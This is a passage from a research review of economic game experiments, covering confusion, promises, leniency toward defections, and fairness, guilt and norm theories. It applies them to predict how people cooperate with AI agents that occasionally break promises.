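- In the third, a computer drew the members' contributions at random, so there was no human example to follow. The members still earned money, and a person could still want to avoid earning more or less than they did.
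- In the fourth, the person responded to the average of three random numbers that had nothing to do with anyone's contribution.

Matching in the fourth table was about two thirds as strong as in the first. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this remaining matching to confusion and to anchoring, the pull of a number just seen. Dislike of unequal earnings accounted for another quarter, conformity for a tenth, and reciprocity for almost nothing. When they repeated the first and last tables with separate groups of people, the share that these three motives did not explain was 59%. It was 45% among people who had shown that they understood the instructions well, so even in that group much of the matching had nothing to do with other people.

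Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued the opposite after training participants more thoroughly. People then gave more to humans than to computers, and the mix of types differed between the two. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of participants in one of the two experiments still wrongly thought that the choice that earns them the most depends on what others give. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that the study had no comparison group with ordinary training, and that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. The training experiments suggest that a preference for humans becomes easier to see once people understand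 the payoffs, but they do not show that confusion is unimportant.

### Social habits

Wang, Li and colleagues thought people give to computers mainly because of social norms. On this view, after a lifetime of sharing with others, a person may keep sharing with programs even while understanding the payoffs correctly. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin mention some support for this from an experiment in which people who said they had treated computers as if they were human gave them more. They point out that a habit strong enough to be misapplied to computers could also be misapplied to strangers in a one-off game. In that case, giving to strangers would not reveal a considered preference either.

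Evidence on quick decisions counts somewhat against the idea that people give out of habit. If giving were automatic, people in a hurry should give at least as much as people with time to think. Goeschl and Lohse (2018) found that time pressure reduced giving among people whose contributions the researchers could confidently interpret as cooperative, so those people seem to have cooperated because they thought about it.

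Personality offers another way to tell the motives apart. In *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) studied Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. They ran one study in which 468 people decided how much money to give to humans or a computer, and two public goods studies of 313 people each, also with human or computer partners. They found evidence of both social preferences and confusion. Their earlier conference abstract, *Kindly Confused?* (2021), reported that "social" variables also predict who cooperates with computers. It is therefore risky to treat everything people give to a computer as a mistake and subtract it from what they give to humans.

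### What this predicts for AI agents

Confusion, habit and concern for people lead to different predictions about an AI agent. Someone who believes matching earns them more, or who matches out of habit, may well match an agent at first, but should do so less and less as they see what it costs them. Someone who matches out of concern for other people should give less to an agent from the start if no person gains from its earnings, and practice should make little difference.

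A reliable agent may even make people stop cooperating sooner. In groups, people learn slowly from their payoffs because the other players' choices keep changing. If an agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma of Anwar and Georgalos, a person who switches to defection immediately earns 37 points instead of 30, and goes back to 30 if they return to cooperation. This gain is harder to learn when the agent sometimes breaks its word. A person who happens to switch to defection in the same round as the agent earns only 17 points, and may conclude that defecting was a mistake.

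People rarely finish learning within a short experiment. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants gave 41% of their tokens to computers before playing nine rounds with humans, and still gave between 27% and 35% afterwards. Giving that has collapsed can also revive when the experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game, according to a University of Trento seminar abstract, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*. The speaker attributed this to self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. A person who has learned to defect against one agent might therefore cooperate again with the next.

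The computers in these experiments were much simpler than AI agents. They could not react to what the person did, and the experimenters usually told people so. An agent that remembers earlier rounds can reward cooperation and punish defection, so a person may earn more by cooperating with it. An agent may also be playing for a user or a company, in which case a person who dislikes unequal earnings can compare their own with those of whoever the agent represents. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that cooperation depends heavily on what happens to a machine's earnings. So giving to such an agent is not necessarily a sign of confusion.

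Researchers could still use a scripted computer as a baseline. Suppose people give 10 tokens to human partners, 8 to an AI agent and 6 to a computer that chooses at random and earns nothing. If people would give 6 tokens to any partner, the agent gets 2 tokens above the baseline and humans get 4, so the agent gets half as much extra cooperation as humans, even though it gets 80% as many tokens in total. This subtraction assumes that confusion and habit are equally strong with all three partners. An agent that talks could violate that assumption, because a person who is unsure how to play may take "I will split this fairly" as a hint about the right move, and the scripted computers never sent messages.

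## Promises, lies and occasional defection between people

The scripted computers made no promises, so the nearest comparison for the agent in the opening example, which keeps its word nine times in ten, is experiments in which people make promises to each other and sometimes break them. These experiments also show how often people keep their promises, which gives a baseline for judging the agent's record.

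### How much talk helps

Psychologists have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more when they can talk first. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of this effect and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by only 0.46. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who had talked face to face would cooperate more than about 89% of those who had not communicated, and the average person who had exchanged written messages would cooperate more than about 68%. Communication helped more in larger groups. Whether it took place before or during a repeated game made no statistically detectable difference.

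Language-model agents usually write, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what effect their messages might have. Even that may be too high, because talking helps partly by letting people judge each other. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 41 of those points (74%) to people working out how cooperative their partner was and acting on it. Promises also mattered, but less. People learn over a lifetime what a reliable human sounds like, but the same signs may mean little in text from a language model.

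### Why people keep promises they could break

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in a game that two people play once. Suppose Anna can either walk away, in which case she and Ben get $5 each, or trust Ben. If she trusts him, Ben can take $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can take $10 and roll a die for her. She then gets $12 unless the die comes up 1, in which case she gets nothing. If Anna ends up with nothing, she cannot tell whether Ben took the $14 or rolled a 1. In some sessions, Ben could first write her a message on a blank sheet of paper.

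A selfish Ben would never roll, whatever he had written, and Anna would expect this and walk away. But when people in Ben's position promised to roll, cooperation was much higher. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt aversion, a dislike of letting down someone whose hopes one has raised. People might instead have behaved well because an experimenter was watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this with a double-blind procedure and found results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

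However, a promise both raises the listener's expectations and commits the speaker. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these two effects. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, with a new partner in each of eight rounds. After each chat, the computer gave one of the two the same choice that Ben had, but in euros. It also switched half of these deciders to a different recipient. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new recipient, but the recipient didn't know, so their expectations stayed the same.

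Deciders who had promised to roll and stayed with the same recipient rolled 73% of the time. Those who had promised to roll but were then paired with a recipient who had received someone else's promise rolled only 54% of the time, even though deciders thought both kinds of recipient had about equally high hopes. Deciders who had promised nothing and stayed with the same recipient rolled 52% of the time. Other people's promises therefore made almost no difference, while a decider's own promise to the recipient raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

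In an anonymous game with no future interaction, people broke 27% of their promises, compared with a tenth for the agent in the example. Someone who keeps cooperating with that agent after a broken promise may not be treating it more leniently because it is a machine, since it is reliable by the standard of human strangers.

In an experiment reported in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011), some forms of communication made efficient cooperation less common among strangers playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players could make public statements before the game, which they could use to coordinate but also to deceive one another.

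### Three ways to answer a defection

In a repeated game, the victim of a broken promise can respond. The harshest strategy that still starts with cooperation is grim trigger, in which a player defects in every round after the partner's first defection. A player who follows tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, and so punishes a defection once and then cooperates again if the partner does. A player who follows tit-for-two-tats defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds.

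*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) classifies rules for responding to defection by whether they are lenient and whether they are forgiving. Lenient players don't punish a first defection, and forgiving players return to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, tit-for-two-tats is both, and grim trigger is neither. In a lenient version of grim trigger, a player stops cooperating permanently only after two consecutive rounds with a defection.

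An illustrative calculation shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a partner defects at random in one round out of ten, whatever the other player does, and the match lasts ten rounds. A player who follows grim trigger is still cooperating in round $t$ only if the partner has cooperated in all $t-1$ earlier rounds, which has probability $0.9^{\,t-1}$. The expected number of rounds in which this player cooperates is

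$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} 0.9^{\,t-1} = \frac{1-0.9^{10}}{0.1} \approx 6.5 .$$

In a ten-round game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then with probability 0.9 in each later round, which averages 9.1 rounds of cooperation. A tit-for-two-tats player cooperates in the first two rounds and then with probability 0.99, which averages 9.92.

| Rule | When the player defects | Rounds in which the player cooperates | Chance of cooperating in round 10 |
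|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Forever after one defection | 65% | 39% |
| Tit-for-tat | Once after each defection | 91% | 90% |
| Lenient grim trigger | Forever after two defections in a row | 97% | 93% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Whenever the last two moves were both defections | 99% | 99% |

The four players cooperate with the same partner, with the same record, at rates ranging from 65% to 99%, even though all four are conditional cooperators in the everyday sense and might well fill in identical contribution tables.

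This partner never reacts, so a more lenient player earns less. With the payoffs of Anwar and Georgalos, cooperating earns 27 points a round on average and defecting earns 35. The grim-trigger player therefore earns about 298 points in total, and the player who follows tit-for-two-tats earns about 271. A player who always defected would earn 350.

Tit-for-tat becomes much less attractive if the partner reacts to what the player does. Suppose the partner also plays tit-for-tat, but slips and defects in one out of ten rounds in which it would otherwise have cooperated. Each slip leads the two to take turns punishing each other by defecting. The tit-for-tat player's cooperation falls from 91% to 78% of rounds, and to 59% in the tenth round. A player who waits for two defections in a row before defecting still cooperates in about 99% of rounds, because a single slip doesn't set off this chain.

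Ten rounds are also too few to tell the lenient players apart. With a partner who defects one time in ten, about 35% of players would never see a defection, and only about 7% would see two in a row early enough to respond. Among the other 93%, a researcher could not distinguish players following tit-for-two-tats from those who would cooperate no matter what. The experiment would need longer matches or an agent designed to sometimes defect twice in a row.

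### When a defection may be an accident

Fudenberg and colleagues studied which of these rules people use when a partner might have defected by mistake. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each match had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In most sessions, the computer changed one move in eight to its opposite. Everyone knew this error rate, and players learned when the computer had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so they had to guess whether a partner's defection was intentional.

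Players always gave up 2 points to cooperate, but the benefit to the partner varied between sessions. When the benefit was 3 points, cooperation was not an equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when the benefit was 4 points, 61% when it was 5 and 59% when it was 8.

Most players in the sessions with higher benefits were lenient. When two players had been cooperating and one defected for the first time, the other kept cooperating in about two thirds of cases, compared with fewer than a third in the sessions with the lowest benefit. When describing their strategies, many players wrote that they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection and stopped cooperating only after two or three.

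Players were much less lenient when they knew that a defection had to be deliberate. In the game with the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with fewer errors and with none:

| Chance that the computer changes a move | Players who cooperate after a partner's first defection | Players who return to cooperation after punishing | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
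| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

The agent in the opening example defects in one round out of ten, which lies between the two error rates. If people saw its defections as slips, these results would predict that most would overlook the first one. If they saw them as choices, the predicted leniency would be closer to the figure in the top row. It could be lower still, because leniency was as low as 13% in other error-free games that Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed.

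A simple calculation shows why it makes sense to wait for a second defection. Suppose that four out of five partners always mean to cooperate, the rest always mean to defect, and the computer changes one move in eight. If a partner defects in the first round, the chance that they are a cooperator drops from 80% to 36%. If they defect again, it drops to 8%. But if they cooperate first and then defect, the two moves cancel out and the chance is back at 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a single defection after a good start should hardly change anyone's mind, while two in a row should change it a great deal.

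Tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only after two defections in a row, works well against rare lapses, but a partner who has worked out the rule can exploit it. A player who follows it will never punish a partner who defects every other round. With the payoffs of Anwar and Georgalos, this player would average 15 points a round, less than the 17 that mutual defection gives.

The result seems solid. FORRT's atlas of repeated studies lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded. The motive behind the leniency matters more for AI partners. Fudenberg and colleagues also had participants divide money with a stranger and fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes. They concluded that lenient players were mainly pursuing their own long-run earnings rather than being kind. If that is right, people don't need to care about a machine to overlook its lapses, as long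 as they expect it to go back to cooperating.

### When people can see what a partner meant

In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), by the same researchers, the computer still changed one move in eight, but players saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move that was played, so they no longer had to guess what their partner had intended. Cooperation rose from 32% to 60% with the lowest benefit and from 59% to 75% with the highest. This made it about as common as in games without errors, or slightly more common.

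When a partner's choice and the outcome differed, 82% of players' next moves matched the choice. Players usually kept cooperating if they lost points because the computer had changed a partner's cooperative move, and usually retaliated if a partner had tried to defect, even when the attempt failed and they gained points. They also used simpler rules than in the earlier experiment, and fewer of them waited for a second defection. So at least some of the apparent patience in that experiment was uncertainty about what the partner had meant.

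A minority also responded to outcomes, in ways that depended on the payoffs. With the lowest benefit, about 15% of players punished accidental defections as if they had been deliberate. With the highest, about 19% forgave a deliberate defection if the computer had randomly changed it to cooperation. Rand and colleagues suggest that the harsher players may have disliked earning less than their partner, whatever the reason. Such players would hold a defection against an AI agent even if they were sure it was a malfunction.

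### When a partner can only claim good intentions

Outside the laboratory, people can't see a partner's intentions, but the partner can state them. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg (2017) tested how much such statements help. The details here come from a working paper on the same experiment, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016). In the experiment, 312 people in Nottingham played the game with an error rate of one in eight. Cooperating again took 2 points from the player and gave the partner either 3 or 4. In half the sessions, players also had to send one of two messages with each move, "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect), and could lie.

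With the higher benefit, messages raised cooperation from 33% to 44% of rounds. With the lower benefit, they did not help. The published article reports that they reduced cooperation, but the evidence is weak. In the working paper, cooperation fell from 25% to 21% of all rounds, which could easily be chance, and from 39% to 28% of first rounds, a borderline result. Arechar and colleagues think a claim to have cooperated is not credible when cooperating isn't worthwhile even in the long run, and that hearing it may make people more suspicious.

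Players chose their message and their move on the same screen, so partners could read the message only after making their own choice. Senders were therefore describing what they had meant to do rather than promising what they would do next. Most messages were honest, with 78% matching the sender's choice when the benefit was higher and 68% when it was lower. But nearly everyone lied at some point, and almost all the lies were claims to have cooperated.

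The overall honesty rate overstates how far a partner can trust the message "I chose A", because it also counts players who admitted to defecting. The published shares give a rough estimate of how often that message was false. With the higher benefit, players chose to cooperate and said so in 44% of rounds, and chose to defect but claimed cooperation in about 22%, so about a third of the claims to have cooperated were false. With the lower benefit, the shares were 20% and about 32%, so around six claims in ten were false. An agent that breaks one promise in ten is far more truthful than either group.

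These lies worked, at least once. The next table gives the share of players who cooperated after a partner's defection, depending on what the partner had said and done in the last two rounds:

| The partner's last two rounds | Higher benefit | Lower benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected but claimed to have cooperated | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 32% | 14% |
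| Defected twice and claimed to have cooperated both times | 16% | 7% |

People were more willing to overlook a defection when the partner claimed good intentions than when the partner admitted to it. After two such claims in a row, few people believed them. This roughly matches the calculation about cooperators and defectors, in which one defection after a good start is probably a slip and two in a row are probably deliberate.

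In this game, a partner who said "I chose A" but defected might have been telling the truth, because the computer sometimes changed players' moves. Such cases were accidents 24% of the time with the higher benefit and 8% with the lower one. The results therefore don't show that people are indifferent to being lied to. If the computer never changed anyone's move, everyone would know that the message was a lie. People could see an AI agent's broken promise as an accident or a lie, depending on whether they think the program malfunctioned or did what it was built to do.

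Cooperation also varies between places. In the sessions without messages and with a benefit of 4 points, players in Nottingham cooperated in 33% of rounds, compared with 49% at Harvard in the same game. This difference is larger than the effect of the messages, so comparing an AI experiment at one university with a human experiment at another could create a false machine penalty or hide a real one.

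### When partners can talk it over

People limited to two fixed messages cannot apologize or explain themselves. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let people chat freely. According to the working paper, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), 458 people in Konstanz played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some could not chat, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. Anwar and Georgalos later used the same game and the same three chat conditions with an AI partner.

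Dvorak and Fehrler also varied what players could see. In some matches, players saw what their partner had chosen. In others, they saw only a signal that was wrong one time in ten, so a partner who always cooperated would appear to defect in a tenth of rounds. To the player, this partner's record would look the same as that of the agent in the opening example.

When players could see each other's choices, a single chat at the start raised cooperation by 53 percentage points, and cooperation fell by only 10 points over the next 11 rounds. When they saw only signals, one chat still raised cooperation a lot at first, but it then fell by 31 to 35 points. Chatting before every round limited the drop to 8 points or less. People used the chats mainly to coordinate and to tell each other what they had seen, and many truthfully reported signals only they received.

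Regular chats also made players more patient. When only the player could see the signal about the partner, 43% of players without a chat cooperated again after they had cooperated and the partner had seemed to defect, compared with 59% with one chat and 73% with a chat before every round. The difference was even larger after rounds in which the player had defected and the partner had seemed to do the same. Only 7% of players who had chatted just at the start then went back to cooperating, compared with 37% of those who could chat again. One promise at the beginning can get cooperation started but does little to restore it after it breaks down.

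An agent that chats before every round has the same opportunity to repair the damage after it defects. It is less clear that repeating "I will split this fairly" would do so, because Dvorak and Fehrler's players could discuss what had just happened, while the repeated promise explains nothing. An agent that sends it again is in much the same position as a player in Nottingham who claims for the second time to have cooperated.

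### Predicting the response to an agent's lapse

The human evidence supports a range of predictions about how people would respond to the agent in the opening example. If the match is long, cooperation pays well and the defection looks like a mistake, between 63% and 77% of people would keep cooperating after the first defection. If everyone knows that the defection was deliberate, between 13% and 42% would. If cooperation pays badly, fewer than a third would overlook a defection, even when it could have been an accident.

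The payoffs in the main AI experiments are fairly generous. In the game that Anwar and Georgalos used, a person who cooperates with a cooperative partner gives up 7 points and gives the partner 30, which favours leniency. It is harder to predict how people will interpret an AI agent's defection, since nobody in these human experiments had to decide whether a partner was malfunctioning. A person who is used to software errors might assume that the defection was an error, while one who believes that a company designed the agent to defect occasionally would see it as a policy.

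Stranger matching, where every partner is new, changes the prediction again. Most of the leniency in these experiments made sense because the same partner would return in the next round and could cooperate or retaliate. With strangers, people have no relationship to protect and no later chance to punish a partner who defected. They could only hold one partner's defection against the next, which makes more sense when the partners are copies of one program than when they are different people.

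## What theories of reciprocity predict for an AI partner

Self-interest can explain why people overlook a lapse by a partner they will play again, but not why they cooperate with a stranger they will never meet again. Researchers have proposed that people may dislike earning more or less than their partner, want to repay good or bad intentions, feel guilty about letting someone down, or follow a social norm. Any of these motives can lead people to match a human partner's cooperation, but each depends on a different feature of the partner that an AI agent may lack.

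### Dislike of unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people will give up money to make earnings more equal. In a two-player game, a player who earns $x_i$ while the partner earns $x_j$ has the utility

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind and β how much they dislike being ahead. A player who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the partner. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below one and never larger than α.

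In the prisoner's dilemma of Anwar and Georgalos, a player who cooperates with a cooperator earns 30 points, the same as the partner. A player who defects earns 37 but is then 37 points ahead, which is worth only 37 − 37β. The player therefore cooperates if

$$30 \ge 37 - 37\beta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta \ge \tfrac{7}{37} \approx 0.19 .$$

If the partner defects, a player who cooperates earns nothing and ends up 37 points behind, so every player defects. Anyone with a β above 0.19 therefore matches the partner's move, regardless of the partner's reasons.

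Now suppose the partner is a program and the player doesn't care what it earns. Both inequality terms drop out, and defecting is again better whatever the program does. Someone who always matches human partners would defect against this program in a one-round game, even if the program was certain to cooperate.

If the partner's earnings do count, its reliability matters a great deal. With a partner who cooperates nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 27 − 3.7α and defecting is worth 35 − 33.3β, so the player needs a β of at least about 0.24 + 0.11α. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a rough spread of α and β in the population, based on experiments in which people divide money. Applying it to this dilemma gives an illustrative prediction:

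| Share of people | α | β | Partner certain to cooperate | Partner cooperates nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | Defect | Defect |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | Cooperate | Defect |

A one-in-ten risk of defection cuts cooperation from 70% to 30%, because a player whose partner defects loses points and falls far behind. The exact figures depend on the assumed spread, but people who dislike inequality have little reason to be lenient in one-shot play.

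Fehr and Schmidt assume that each player in a larger group compares their payoff with every other member's and averages the results. In the four-player public goods game with a return of 0.4, a player who keeps one token while the other three give everything gains 0.6. This also puts the player one token ahead of each of the others, which lowers the player's utility by β. The player will therefore give everything only if β is at least 0.6.

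If one of the three partners is an AI whose earnings the player ignores, only two comparisons remain. If the player still divides by three, the inequality from keeping a token lowers utility by only two thirds of β, so full giving needs a β of at least 0.9. Nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population has a β that high. If the player instead averages over the two remaining people, the threshold returns to 0.6. If all the partners are AIs whose earnings the player ignores, this motive disappears.

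The theory does not settle which of these cases applies. Fehr and Schmidt say that whom people compare themselves with is an empirical question and probably depends on social context and closeness.

An AI that always gives and whose earnings do count would make cooperation slightly easier. With a return of 0.5, four people can sustain giving only if all of them have a β above 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt put the chance of that at about 2.6%. If the AI replaces one of the four, only three people need a β that high, and the chance rises to 6.4%.

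### Repaying intentions

Inequality aversion makes no distinction between a partner who chose to be fair and one who had no alternative. Rabin's 1993 model does. As Fehr and Schmidt describe it, people reward fair intentions and punish unfair ones, and consider an intention unfair if the partner chooses to leave them with less than an equitable share. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine intentions with outcomes. They define the kindness of partner $j$ as

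$$\varphi_j = \vartheta_j\,\Delta_j ,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the person's earnings minus the partner's, and $\vartheta_j$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the partner intended the result. If a person cooperates and an agent defects, $\Delta_j$ is −37. A fully deliberate defection then has a kindness of −37, but if the person sets $\vartheta_j$ at 0.4 because the agent seems to have malfunctioned, it is only about −15.

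To find out how people judge kindness, Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone divided 10 francs with them. The students rated each division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind):

| What the student receives | The other person could choose any division | The other person had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 francs | +62 | +41 |
| 2 francs | −72 | −32 |

When someone had no choice, a kind act lost about a third of its kindness, while an unkind act lost more than half of its unkindness. If people think an AI agent could not have acted otherwise, this difference helps an agent that is usually fair, because its defections lose more of their effect than its fair acts do.

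An occasional defection might also make an AI agent's cooperation look kinder, because it shows that the agent is able to defect. People may assume that an agent that never defects is unable to. In the questionnaire, students rated the kindness of a gift of 8 francs at +41 if the giver could not have given less, but at +61 or more if the giver could have. Applying this result to AI agents is speculative, because the students were rating imagined gifts between people. The defection would also count against the agent.

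Experiments with real money confirm that intentions matter. In Blount's 1995 study, people played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Responders accepted lower offers when they knew that a random device had set them. Some still rejected unequal offers from the device, so outcomes mattered to them too. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, criticize the study because responders who faced human proposers also had to make decisions as proposers, and because Blount deceived some participants about where the offers came from.

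Their own experiment avoided both problems. Players A and B started with 12 points each. A could give B up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 from B. B could then give points to A, or spend points to punish A, who lost three for each point B spent. A chose the move in one version. In the other, an experimenter threw two dice in front of B to determine A's move, with odds that matched how often people had chosen each move in an earlier experiment. No B behaved entirely selfishly when A chose, but 30% did when the dice decided. The other Bs still responded to moves set by the dice, but more weakly on average.

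The dice are only a partial model of an AI partner. A person still received A's earnings, so B could respond to the inequality even without an intention to repay. With an AI agent, there may be neither an intention nor a person who receives the earnings. But a language model picks between options and can explain its choice, so its defection may look more deliberate than a throw of the dice. A promise may strengthen this impression, because an agent that has just written "I will split this fairly" can seem to people to know what fairness requires.

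It is less certain that intentions explain matching in public goods games. Katuščák and Miklánek attributed almost none of the matching to reciprocity. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher list several earlier experiments in which intentions had little or no effect on rewards. They suspect this was partly because, in some of those experiments, the first player could only be more or less kind and could never hurt the second.

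### Guilt

Battigalli and Dufwenberg turned Charness and Dufwenberg's idea of guilt aversion into a general theory in 2007. In the theory's simplest form, a person feels guilt in proportion to how far their choice leaves the partner's earnings below what the partner expected. Let $\theta$ be the person's sensitivity to guilt and $q$ the probability the partner assigns to the person cooperating.

In the same prisoner's dilemma, a partner who cooperates expects $30q$ points and gets none if the person defects. Defecting gains the person 7 points, so they cooperate if

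$$30q\,\theta \ge 7, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta \ge \frac{7}{30q}.$$

If a cooperating partner is sure that the person will cooperate, the person does so only if θ is at least 0.23. If the partner thinks the chance is 50%, the threshold doubles to 0.47. With a defecting partner, the person would have to give up 17 points to avoid a disappointment of $20q$, so θ must be at least 0.85 even when $q$ is one. Someone with a θ of 0.5 therefore cooperates with a cooperating partner who is confident of their cooperation, and defects if that partner defects.

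The relevant $q$ is the person's own guess about what the partner expects. Someone who thinks that a program expects nothing, or that disappointing it harms nobody, has no reason to feel guilty towards it, but may still feel guilty towards a human who receives its earnings.

An agent's promise does not oblige the listener to do anything. In Vanberg's experiment, promises bound the people who made them. The agent's message could still cause guilt if the listener takes it to mean that the agent expects fair treatment in return, which raises $q$. But the theory suggests that getting the listener to make a promise would work better. This simple version of the theory also leaves out anger, so a broken promise reduces cooperation only by making the listener expect another defection.

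### Social norms

In Bicchieri's 2006 account, people follow a social norm if they think it applies to their situation, expect enough others to follow it, and believe that enough others think they should follow it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, model a person's loss from breaking a norm as $\gamma(c^* - c)^2$, where $c$ is the person's contribution, $c^*$ is the norm, and $\gamma$ is how much the person cares about the norm.

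In the four-player public goods game, each token a person gives costs them 0.6. They stop giving when one more token would reduce the cost of breaking the norm by less than that, which happens at

$$c = c^* - \frac{0.3}{\gamma}.$$

If the norm is a fixed amount, the person gives a fixed amount regardless of what others give. If the norm is to give what others give, $c^*$ is the others' average, and the person gives slightly less than that. With an illustrative γ of 0.1, the person gives 3 tokens less than the others' average, or nothing if that average is below 3. Many conditional cooperators also give slightly less than others do.

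This formula does not include the partner's earnings or feelings, so a person could follow the norm with an AI even if nobody gained from it, as long as they think the norm applies to machines.

Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people apply the same norms to language models as to people, using 2,658 participants from representative British and American samples. Participants earned a bonus if they correctly guessed how most others would rate an action, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). In the British experiment, either a person divided £10 with someone else or a language model did so on the person's behalf. An equal split got the highest rating in both cases, but participants rated eight of the 11 possible splits lower when the model made them. The rating was 0.21 lower for giving away £4 and 0.20 lower for the equal split. Because the drop was about the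 same for a fair split as for a slightly unfair one, people may dislike the delegation itself rather than hold models to a stricter standard of fairness.

Participants in the American experiment rated how appropriate it is to reject an offer in an ultimatum game. They thought it significantly more acceptable to reject a generous offer when it came from a model, but not a low one. An AI's unfairness therefore does not appear to make retaliation more acceptable, but its generosity may earn it less goodwill. This evidence is indirect, because the models always acted for a human and the ratings did not cover how people should treat a model that cooperates.

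### Who receives the AI's earnings

Inequality aversion, reciprocity and guilt all give people more reason to cooperate if someone benefits from what the agent earns. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that 132 of 160 earlier studies had not told participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Each of these made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. Some simply chose a division, while others chose after the partner had made a move that helped or hurt them. The machine partners imitated human behaviour, and the researchers varied who received their earnings:

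| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine | The machine keeps them | 13.4% | About 0 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | About 0 |
| Machine | Participants are not told | 14.5% | About 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a person needs a β of at least 0.19 to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate. By these estimates, the average person would cooperate with a reliable machine if a human received its earnings, and defect if nobody did. If the machine defected one time in ten, the threshold would be about 0.24 for someone who doesn't mind earning less than their partner, so the average person would be close to indifferent even if a human received the machine's earnings. This is again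 an illustration, since β varies widely between people. None of the averages reaches the 0.6 needed for full giving in the public goods game, even with human partners.

The evidence on reciprocity is less clear. With human partners, participants put 0.13 more weight on the partner's earnings after a helpful move and 0.10 more after a harmful one. The difference is only 0.03, so participants hardly distinguished between kind and unkind partners in this game. Von Schenk and colleagues interpret the added weight after harmful moves as forgiveness. Both effects disappeared when the partner was a machine whose earnings went to no human.

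People who don't know who gets a machine's earnings may believe that nobody does, because then their selfishness hurts nobody. Among participants who had money at stake and weren't told who got the machine's earnings, 42% said afterwards that nobody did. Only 18% said so in a separate group who read the same instructions but had no choices to make.

The effect of having a person receive an AI's earnings depends on the decision. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points in each of ten rounds, either with another person or the language model GPT-5.4. A player could accept a proposed division or make a counteroffer, but delay reduced what both could earn. In one of the two AI versions, nobody received the model's points. In the other, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what the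 model had earned against someone else, instead of their own earnings.

Participants opened with an average offer of 41.7 points to humans and 38.2 to the model. The average offer to the model was almost the same, at 38.3, when a human might benefit. But participants were then more tolerant of unequal offers from the model, accepting 97.6% of its opening offers below 50 points, compared with 86.0% when nobody would benefit.

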